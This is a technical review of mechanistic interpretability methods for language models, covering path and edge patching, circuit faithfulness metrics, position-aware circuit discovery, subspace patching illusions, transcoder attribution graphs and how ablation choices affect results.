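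Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total. Writing the network out in full gives every path its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ ignores what f₀ writes, a researcher replaces x₃ with another input and leaves the other three copies alone. Selecting important nodes cannot express this claim, because both layers matter. However, the number of paths doubles with each added layer. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, so it has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths even if each attention layer counts as a single block.

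Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. They compared the model's loss on each token before and after replacing the supposedly unimportant paths. On their scale, 0% means the explanation does no better than one in which the induction heads don't matter.

| What the induction heads read, according to the explanation | Explained |
| --- | --- |
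| The tokens directly, plus one previous-token head | 28.2% |
| The same positions through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Also a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also the token to be copied, when one head chooses where to attend | 73.5% |

The last step came from looking at where the explanation failed. One of the two heads also seemed to repeat earlier tokens regardless of what came before them, so "induction head" described it too narrowly. A list of nodes would have included the same head at every stage.

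### The IOI circuit under edge ablation

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested its faithfulness by ablating nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test by ablating edges. When they did this at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness score was well over 100%, compared with the original 87%.

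Edge ablation corrupts connections that node ablation leaves clean, so the higher score suggests that, on balance, those connections work against the right answer, as C does in the second row of the invented example. Miller and colleagues found the result concerning because this version of the test matches the original hypothesis most closely. Scores were consistently lower when the test did not distinguish token positions, and they depended on the replacement values.

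The average hides large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full network's logit difference is close to zero. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio, which lets high and low scores cancel out.

Node scores can also make a search method look worse than it is. Earlier researchers tested three methods on tiny transformers whose programs they knew. Two of the methods scored nodes, so the researchers converted those scores to edges by including every edge between two important nodes, whether or not the network used it. Miller and colleagues scored edges directly and used a reference circuit that matched the replacement values. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly.

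They advise testing a circuit in the units that define it, with edge ablation for a set of edges and position-specific ablation for a circuit that specifies token positions. This was not standard practice. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same combination of units, positions, replacement values and other settings.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) tests whether circuits with different sets of edges are different mechanisms. The test changes the words in a task while keeping the rule the same.

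Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and then the same five tokens again. The network should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five with other random tokens. All the tokens in a prompt come either from one of four bands, defined by how often tokens occur in the training data, or from a control mixture weighted by frequency.

The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of the prompts correctly. The smallest answered only 30% to 67% correctly, so its results are less reliable. Removing any of the circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

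The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them. It also shows the *universal core*, the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions. The last two columns give the percentage-point gain in accuracy from adding one band's edges to the core.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Core's share of circuit accuracy | Gain, own band | Gain, other bands |
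| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band. The difference was statistically reliable but small compared with the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches. Still, circuits from different searches performed almost equally well on each other's test prompts.

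#### Transfer across bands

The added edges helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own band. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats this as evidence that the edges are generic and calls the pattern "phantom specialization".

This evidence is hard to interpret because the added edges may not match the paper's definition. The paper defines them as edges selected in only one condition, but the gain on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models. If the added set contains only single-condition edges, those edges can replace everything else outside the core. If it also contains edges that several bands share, high transfer is much less surprising. The paper also states that single-condition edges contribute negligible accuracy, which seems to fit the second reading better, although redundant edges could also explain it.

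The shared edges, those that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, are better evidence because they closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. This suggests that the bands share most of what the copying task requires.

Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands got 92.1% of higher-frequency prompts right, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands got only 71.7% of lower-frequency prompts right. The paper attributes this to size, since the lower-frequency circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the higher-frequency ones. The 20-point gap still means the circuits are not fully interchangeable. The higher-frequency circuits probably omit edges needed for rarer tokens.

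#### Interchange tests and controls

The researchers also took the residual stream at the final token of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, and crossing bands changed that rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The scores support a common mechanism less strongly than they appear to. They come from each model's best layer, which was usually close to the last, and the stream that late in a model gives little information about how each band reached the answer. The test shows that the bands store the answer in a compatible form.

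A separate control tested whether the method could detect two mechanisms at all. The researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, ablating the later attention heads damaged only the copying, while ablating the later MLPs damaged only the lookup. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a mean transfer of −6%, whereas circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly. The method can therefore detect a clean split, although the mechanisms in a pretrained model may be mixed and harder to separate.

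On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, the edges transferred at 94% to 99% between bands with matched word lengths. This replication provides less evidence about phantom specialization than the copying task does, because there was little structural difference to explain. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band. Low-frequency circuits were also not consistently larger, and the direction of the uneven transfer reversed in four of the five models.

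#### Source-level and edge-level scores

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of scoring the same set of edges. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only those edges clean. *Source-level* evaluation keeps all the outgoing edges clean for every component that sends at least one edge in the set.

The universal core scored between 12% and 62% at edge level, but between 51% and 99% at source level. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where edges that get about 12% of prompts right by themselves appear to get about 97% right when tested at source level. Complete circuits in the four larger models could gain at most 12 points, because they already scored 88% to 96% at edge level.

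The paper calls the gap "inflation" and recommends edge-level scores as the main measure. That is right for claims about particular edges. But an explanation given only in terms of components includes all the connections between them, so a high source-level score supports it. In the largest model, the core's components are nearly sufficient for copying even though its edges are not.

Many different sets of edges can perform the task, but the coarse score doesn't show this. An edge-level description may be over-specified if it presents one of those sets as the only mechanism. As with two interchangeable heads, a researcher can fix this by describing the redundant edges as alternatives or by describing the circuit in terms of whole components. To choose between these fixes, a researcher can repeat the search, keep the edges that appear in most runs, and test each circuit on the other conditions'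 prompts. Repeating the search takes a lot of compute, since extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

### Token positions

The circuits in that study keep or remove each edge at every token position. If two bands use the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit keeps it at both, which can make transfer look better than it is.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors in searches that add up an edge's scores over positions. Opposite effects cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Many small effects can also outweigh a large local one, so an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both.

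They measured both errors on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by changing how they combined the scores. Preventing cancellation replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, and taking each edge's largest score instead of its total replaced 17.5%. Using different samples of prompts with the same scoring method replaced only about 4%, so most of the change came from how they treated positions.

Their method scores each edge separately at each position. Like EAP, it multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of the metric. Attention also moves information between positions, so they patch one query, key or value vector at a time, recompute the head's output, and score that change the same way.

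#### Aligning different prompts

Individual token positions are easy to compare when every prompt has the same length. In ordinary text, the fifth token might be a noun in one prompt and a verb in another, so Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans, which they call a *schema*. In the year-completion task, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span, even though "Black Plague" has more tokens.

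The search treats each span as one position. It scores an edge between two spans by adding the scores of all the matching token-level edges, then averaging the sum over the prompts. Effects within a span can still cancel when their scores are added, so a span that is too broad can bring back the original problem on a smaller scale.

The choice of spans affected how faithful the circuits were. A language model that proposed a schema from the text alone put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When the researchers also told it which tokens most affected the network's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. The corrupted prompts change only the last two digits, so this split isolates the digits that vary. Small circuits were less faithful when the year was one span than when it was split, but larger circuits were more faithful.

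#### Size and faithfulness

Position-aware circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Haklay and colleagues found a similar advantage for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama. They mainly measured how often the circuit and the full network chose the same next token.

The reduction in edges is partly due to how the circuits are defined. An ordinary circuit must include an edge at every position, even if the edge is needed at only one. Removing the unused copies makes the circuit more precise, but a circuit with a hundredth as many edges is not necessarily a hundred times simpler to explain, because the explanation must now specify where each edge acts, and the schema is an additional assumption.

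A schema that suits one network may not suit another. For IOI in Llama 3 8B, the automatically generated schemas gave slightly more faithful circuits than the schema researchers had designed from what they knew about GPT-2 small.

All prompts under one schema must also have their spans in the same order. In IOI, the indirect object can come before or after the subject ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"), so a schema with one span for each role cannot cover both orders. Labelling the spans "first name" and "second name" allows both orders, but each span then contains the indirect object in some prompts and the subject in others, so averaging over the prompts mixes the two roles.

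## Do the results hold for directions and learned features inside a component?

A patch on one edge at one token position still replaces the whole vector sent along that edge. That vector can carry more than one variable, as the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads do. To change one variable without changing the others, a researcher has to intervene on a unit smaller than a component.

Single neurons are often a poor choice of unit because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons. If so, the natural unit is a *direction*, which is a fixed combination of neurons, or a *subspace*, which is the space spanned by several directions.

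### Patching a direction

Patching a direction changes how far an activation extends along it and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Let v be a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction. The *projection* p of an activation onto v is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Patching from a source run into a base run gives:

patched activation = base activation + (p(source) − p(base)) × v

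Suppose two neurons jointly encode a position and a name. The position is the projection of their activations onto (0.6, 0.8), and the name is the projection onto the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6).

| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Position | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Source | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | −2.2 |
| Base with neuron 1 patched | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
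| Base with the position direction patched | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Patching neuron 1 changes both variables but sets neither to its source value. Patching the direction transfers the position and leaves the name unchanged, but it also sets neuron 1 to 4.2, which is higher than its value in either run.

D and R apply to directions as they do to components. The right direction is hard to find because there are infinitely many. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until patching it changes the output as the explanation predicts, but this training can also find directions that produce that change for the wrong reason.

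### The dormant-pathway illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, illustrates the problem using a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden neurons. H1 and H3 both equal x, and H2 is always 0. The output is 2 × H2 + H3. (The paper gives H2 a weight of −2, which only reverses a sign in what follows.) Only H3 carries x to the output. H1 is *disconnected*, because the output doesn't depend on it. H2 is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but never varies.

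The table shows patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Patch | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H1 alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H1 and H2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 alone | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row mixes H1 and H2 equally. The two projections differ by 4/√2 because H1 differs, so the patch adds 2 to both neurons. The change in H2 then raises the output to 5, as if the patch had transferred the input. Patching either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because H1 doesn't affect the output and H2 has the same value for both inputs.

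Comparing noising with denoising does not reveal the problem, because the misleading direction and H3 both have D = R = 1 when x = 5 is the clean run and x = 1 the corrupted one. Adding up the scores does reveal it. This network is linear, so the scores of any three directions at right angles must sum to 1, but these two alone sum to 2. The third direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has a score of −1. In an ordinary run it exactly cancels the misleading direction, which is why patching H1 and H2 together has no effect.

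#### Name positions in GPT-2 small

The same pattern appeared in the IOI task. The researchers looked for a direction that carries information to the Name Movers about whether "John" came first or second. They patched between prompts such as "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John", so a successful patch makes the network predict "John" instead of "Mary". They trained one direction in the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token.

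"Mary" is the right answer to both prompts, so the clean and corrupted logit differences are about equal and the denominator of D would be close to zero. The researchers instead divided the drop in the logit difference by the original logit difference. On this scale, 100% means the network has no preference between the names, and 200% would mean an equally strong preference for the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP: drop | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: drop | Stream: answers flipped |
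| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Null part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole component | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The *null part* of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero. For the stream direction, it is the part that the Name Movers' query weights map to zero, although it may still affect other components.

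Patching the MLP direction has a large effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without its null part, which cannot reach the output by itself. The stream direction passes both comparisons. The size of its effect is also plausible, because Wang and colleagues had earlier lowered the logit difference by 128% on the same scale by inverting the position signal in all four S-Inhibition Heads.

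Two further checks support this reading. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the S-Inhibition Heads wrote different amounts along the stream direction for the two name orders. The researchers also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This direction affected the answer more than the original one, so the effect does not depend on what the MLP learned.

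#### Facts in GPT-2 XL

The researchers tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 40 pairs of facts it knew. For each pair, they trained a separate MLP direction and patched it from one prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", into the other, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching many of these directions changed the model's answer to the one for the first prompt, for example from Paris to Rome. Removing the null part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

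This result helps explain why the editing method ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where other tests find no sign of that fact. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to one MLP's output weights. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proves that every patch along a single direction has an equivalent edit of this kind at the patched token. An edit can therefore succeed by using a dormant pathway, so its success is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact.

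The researchers expect such directions to be common, though their argument is informal. The hidden layer of a GPT-2 MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream, so in GPT-2 small at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. If an earlier component writes a signal to the stream, an unused MLP will usually pick it up somewhere in those dimensions. The remaining dimensions can write almost anything back to the stream. Training only has to find a direction that combines the two. Patching the residual stream is safer because all the information from earlier layers has to pass through the stream.

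### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They note that the toy network can be read as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of directions over another.

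They also argue that the null-part test rejects good directions. Everyone agrees that neuron H3 performs the computation, but part of its direction lies in the null space of the output weights. With that part removed, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on whether the vector is rescaled. Removing the null part leaves a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues patch with it unchanged, although the patching formula requires a length of 1. They state that rescaling would make the failure worse, but with rescaling H3 gives 5 and passes. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than H3. The null-part test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network either way, because there is only one output and every direction that affects it has the same remaining part. The test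 is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the output weights can read 768 dimensions.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider an answer-flip rate of 4.2% a failure to find any structure. They also warn that a percentage drop can be large even when nothing important changes. If the network's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. That is less of a concern for IOI, where the average logit difference was about 3.3 and a 46.7% drop is about 1.5. The position signal also comes from four heads, so one component could matter even if it can't flip the answer by itself.

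Wu and colleagues object that the factual-recall experiment trains and tests a direction on the same pair of facts, which risks overfitting. The explanation the experiment tests is also trivial, because its only variable is the answer to the source prompt. They recommend training the direction on many examples and testing it on others.

In their own IOI experiments, a trained direction flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, which agrees with the original results. No direction within a single layer-8 head flipped any. Intervening on heads 6 and 10 together, the two S-Inhibition Heads in that layer, flipped less than 20%, and the rate kept rising as the researchers added heads. They conclude that the position variable is spread over many heads. A single head may still carry part of the signal, since a head that supplied a quarter of it would probably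 flip no answers either. Logit differences would show how much each head contributes.

The disagreement is partly about what the explanation means. Patching the MLP direction confirms that setting it can change the answer. But circuit explanations are usually claims about what happens in ordinary runs, and the whole-MLP patch contradicts the claim that the MLP passes on the position of "John" in those runs.

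The most useful comparison is therefore between patching a direction and patching the whole component that contains it. If patching the direction has a much larger effect, that effect needs another explanation. The component must be small enough for the comparison to reveal the problem. In the toy network, patching H1 and H2 reveals it, but patching all three neurons gives 5 and hides it. The comparison can also wrongly flag a genuine signal that shares a component with an opposing signal. To distinguish these cases, it helps to check whether the component's output along the relevant direction varies in ordinary runs.

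### Explanations built from learned features

Unlike distributed alignment search, *sparse autoencoders* don't require a hypothesis about which variable to look for. They are small networks that learn to write each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A *transcoder* is similar but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation.

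Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained them on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. The largest one for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

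To explain a single prompt, they add the remaining errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, whatever its features are, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. They draw the resulting model's features, and the effects of those features on each other, as an *attribution graph*.

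Because attention is frozen, the graphs can't explain why the network attends to particular tokens. On a prompt where "Aunt Sally" appears earlier and the text ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the network attended to it. For the same reason, a graph of the IOI task would omit the central link from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers.

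#### Too many features or too few

Learned features can be too fine-grained. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew, so the researchers group related features by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features affect the same later features, so treating them as one unit loses little.

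A feature's label can also be too coarse. The researchers first thought that one feature in the addition circuit meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responds only when a 6 and a 9 are added. The first label wrongly implies that the feature is also active for 7 + 8.

Interventions on the same circuit gave mixed results. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly computes 36 + 59 as 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then give an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits.

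### Perturbing the replacement and the original

A researcher can test whether a replacement model works like the original by making the same change in both and comparing the effects.

1. Run both models on the same prompt and save their activations.
2. Repeat the runs with the same change at one layer and token position, such as a change in the strength of a feature.
3. At each later layer, subtract the saved activations from the new ones. This gives one vector for each model, which shows how the change has spread.
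4. Compare the two vectors. Cosine similarity measures whether they point the same way, and normalised squared error also reflects their size.

One layer after the change, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original's vector, the lowest possible error at a similarity of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the discrepancy at that point is in the direction of the change, not its size. Over later layers, the direction gradually became less accurate and the size could become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstructed the activations better.

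The researchers also tested the graphs' predictions about pairs of features. They removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later ones. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.72.

Some of this agreement comes from how the test works. With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another follows almost entirely from fixed weights, so an experiment that suppresses the first feature is nearly certain to confirm it. The informative predictions are about indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A also lowers C when A excites B and B excites C. In most case studies, the researchers also changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was greatest. They describe this as coarse validation. Other researchers can run similar interventions with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool that sets features to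 chosen values and records how the output changes.

### The right output from a different computation

To be faithful, a replacement model should take the same steps as the original, which is a stronger requirement than faithfulness in a circuit's score. The research post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows how a replacement can fail to do this even when every output is right.

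The post uses a network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer detect whether each pair differs:

- e = max(a − b − 1, 0) and f = max(b − a − 1, 0)
- g = max(c − d − 1, 0) and h = max(d − c − 1, 0)

A neuron in the second layer computes i = max(e + f + g + h − 1, 0), which equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs whose answer is true and wrote the final answer directly. The resulting graph therefore shows the network's two-step computation as a single step.

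A perturbation would show the difference. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so e and g are both 1 and the answer is 1. If we set e to 0 after the first layer, the network computes max(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1, 0) = 0. The transcoder's active features were computed from the inputs before this change, so the replacement still gives 1 unless the change activates a second-layer feature.

The training objective encourages this shortcut. It penalises active features, but an already active feature can write to another layer with little added penalty. Even when the penalty depends on the size of a feature's output vectors, it uses their combined length. Two vectors of equal length at right angles have a combined length about 1.4 times that of one, so a second output adds less to the penalty than a second feature would.

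Evidence from language models is less direct because no one knows the true circuits in these models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, didn't have this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the ordinary graphs came from all layers. These results fit the proposed shortcut, but the Gemma transcoders came from different sources, so other differences in training may have contributed. The experiments were part of a one-week project.

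Merging layers gives a description at a better level if the later layers only strengthen the same signal. Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a graph from ordinary transcoders. The cross-layer graph reduced this path to features in the first layer, but it also left out the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the ordinary graph showed. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* suggests checking whether the intermediate result lies in a different direction from the final one. If it does, the network has probably transformed the signal, and merging the steps makes the explanation under-specified.

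Commenters on the post questioned whether a different computation matters if its predictions are right. One argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it causes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input. Changing an intermediate value, as with e above, could still distinguish them.

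### Dividing the weights instead

A replacement model can diverge from the original because it is a separate set of functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) avoids this by dividing up the network's own weights. It applies Goodfire's adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

VPD splits each weight matrix into a sum of *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. An extra term covers whatever the subcomponents miss, so the parts add up to the original weights. A subcomponent can span several attention heads, which makes it useful for studying variables that no single head carries.

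A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.

1. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. One with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear.
2. Rebuild the weights from the results and run the network.
3. Measure the KL divergence from the original output, which should be small.
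4. Repeat with other combinations, some of them random and some chosen by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible.

Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a weaker test than removing them in every combination. Suppose the logit difference is 3, with A adding 2 and B subtracting 2. Removing only A lowers it to 1, and removing only B raises it to 5, but removing both leaves it at 3. Removing them together therefore makes both look unimportant, although each affects the output. Braun and colleagues require the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant parts is removed, so A and B both count as important.

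The requirement handles backups less well. If A and B can each do the same job, labelling A important and B unimportant meets the requirement, because changing B doesn't affect the output as long as A is intact. VPD also favours having as few important parts as possible, so it may identify only one of the two, as ACDC does with an OR gate.

Braun and colleagues report that VPD splits features less than transcoders do and gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts. VPD's training partly optimises for withstanding harmful removals, so a stronger test would use new prompts and a different way of choosing what to remove. The tests only shrink or remove subcomponents, which can show that a subcomponent matters but not which variable it carries.

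## When does the mismatch come from the intervention itself?

Shrinking or removing part of a network can put the rest of it in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. The network may then do things that the explanation does not cover, so a correct explanation can fail the test.

Suppose a neuron computes max(s + h − 3, 0), where the signal s is 3 when a name repeats and 0 otherwise. The input h comes from a head that writes 2 on every prompt, so the neuron outputs 2 when a name repeats and 0 otherwise. An explanation in which the head carries no information about names is correct, and it predicts that noising the head will have no effect. Replacing h with its value on another prompt leaves it at 2, so the prediction holds and the disruption score D is 0. Setting h to zero makes the neuron output max(3 + 0 − 3, 0) = 0 even when a name repeats, so the behaviour disappears and D is 1.

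It would be wrong to give a different explanation, that the network doesn't need the head at all, because the neuron depends on the constant 2. So whether the failed test counts against an explanation depends on what the explanation implies about the head.

### What each replacement removes

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Everything the component writes, including constants | Nothing |
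| Mean over a dataset | Differences between prompts | The constant part |
| Activation from a paired prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Everything the two prompts share |
| Activation from a random prompt | The link to the current prompt | A realistic value, which may carry another prompt's answer |
| Noise added to the input | Much of the identity of the noised tokens | The other tokens, and sometimes enough to recover the answer |

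Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to explain the advantage of paired prompts. The network's activations on this prompt reflect the landmark, but also that the text is in English and that it states a location. Zeroing a component can disturb any of this information. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation changes only the language.

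Paired prompts miss components that track something both prompts share, such as the order of the names. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that the mean can reveal these components, because their activations differ between pairs. However, the network may never produce the mean value. For example, a component that writes 1 for one order and −1 for the other has a mean of 0.

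*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is also no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. One alternative, optimal ablation, uses the constant that raises the model's loss the least.

Sometimes the choice of replacement activations makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples add one to every sum. When the researchers replaced the relevant heads' activations, the network returned to ordinary addition on every test prompt, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or activations from another prompt.

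In other cases the choice of replacement value matters a lot. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests how well different rankings find the backup heads in the IOI circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time scored 0.60 when their outputs were replaced with zero and 0.75 when they were replaced with the mean. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for the removal of other heads, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements tested. A better-designed test can therefore be less sensitive to the replacement value.

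A high score under zero replacement can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in several languages, a comparison set of heads in a Llama model kept more of the model's accuracy than the proposed circuit did when everything else was zeroed. But removing the comparison heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the zeroing may have removed heads that were interfering with the answer.

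A researcher can check for this error by repeating the test, replacing the component's output with its mean and then with its activations from other prompts. If the mismatch appears only when the output is set to zero, and the output barely varies between prompts, the network probably depends on a constant from the component rather than on information about the task.

### Added noise

Researchers usually add random noise to the input embeddings of important tokens, then denoise components to see which ones restore the answer. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping a token for a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum".

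On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in importance around the MLPs of layer 16. With token swaps, the peak was barely visible, and noise made it two to five times as high. Noise does not always exaggerate importance, however, and on some arithmetic tasks in the larger model GPT-J, token swaps gave the sharper result.

The IOI circuit shows how noise could lead a researcher to reject a good explanation. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by swapping the token or by adding noise, and then restored the S-Inhibition Heads. The recovery score R was 1.04 after the swap but only 0.49 after noise. Someone who used only noise might conclude that the heads depend on another component outside the circuit.

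The Name Movers' attention suggests another explanation, that noise disrupts the mechanism itself. Zhang and Nanda suspect this but call their evidence tentative. On clean prompts, the heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. A token swap exchanges the two names' roles and preserves the pattern. With noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John", and restoring the S-Inhibition Heads did not correct this.

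Alternatively, noise may remove more information than the swap, which still leaves a repeated name. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" would help separate the two explanations, because the prompt would still be ordinary text but no name would repeat. If R stays near 1, the noise itself is the likely problem. If R falls to about 0.5, the S-Inhibition Heads probably do not carry everything that the corruption removed.

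The strength of the noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is slightly too weak, the network can still recover the right answer. Like Zhang and Nanda, they recommend using corrupted prompts instead, and adding noise only when no suitable prompt exists.

### Divergent representations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a patched activation *divergent* if it lies outside the range that the network naturally produces for the intended class.

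Even combining two natural activations can produce one outside the natural set. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some patches will leave the natural set unless that set is a box aligned with the coordinates.

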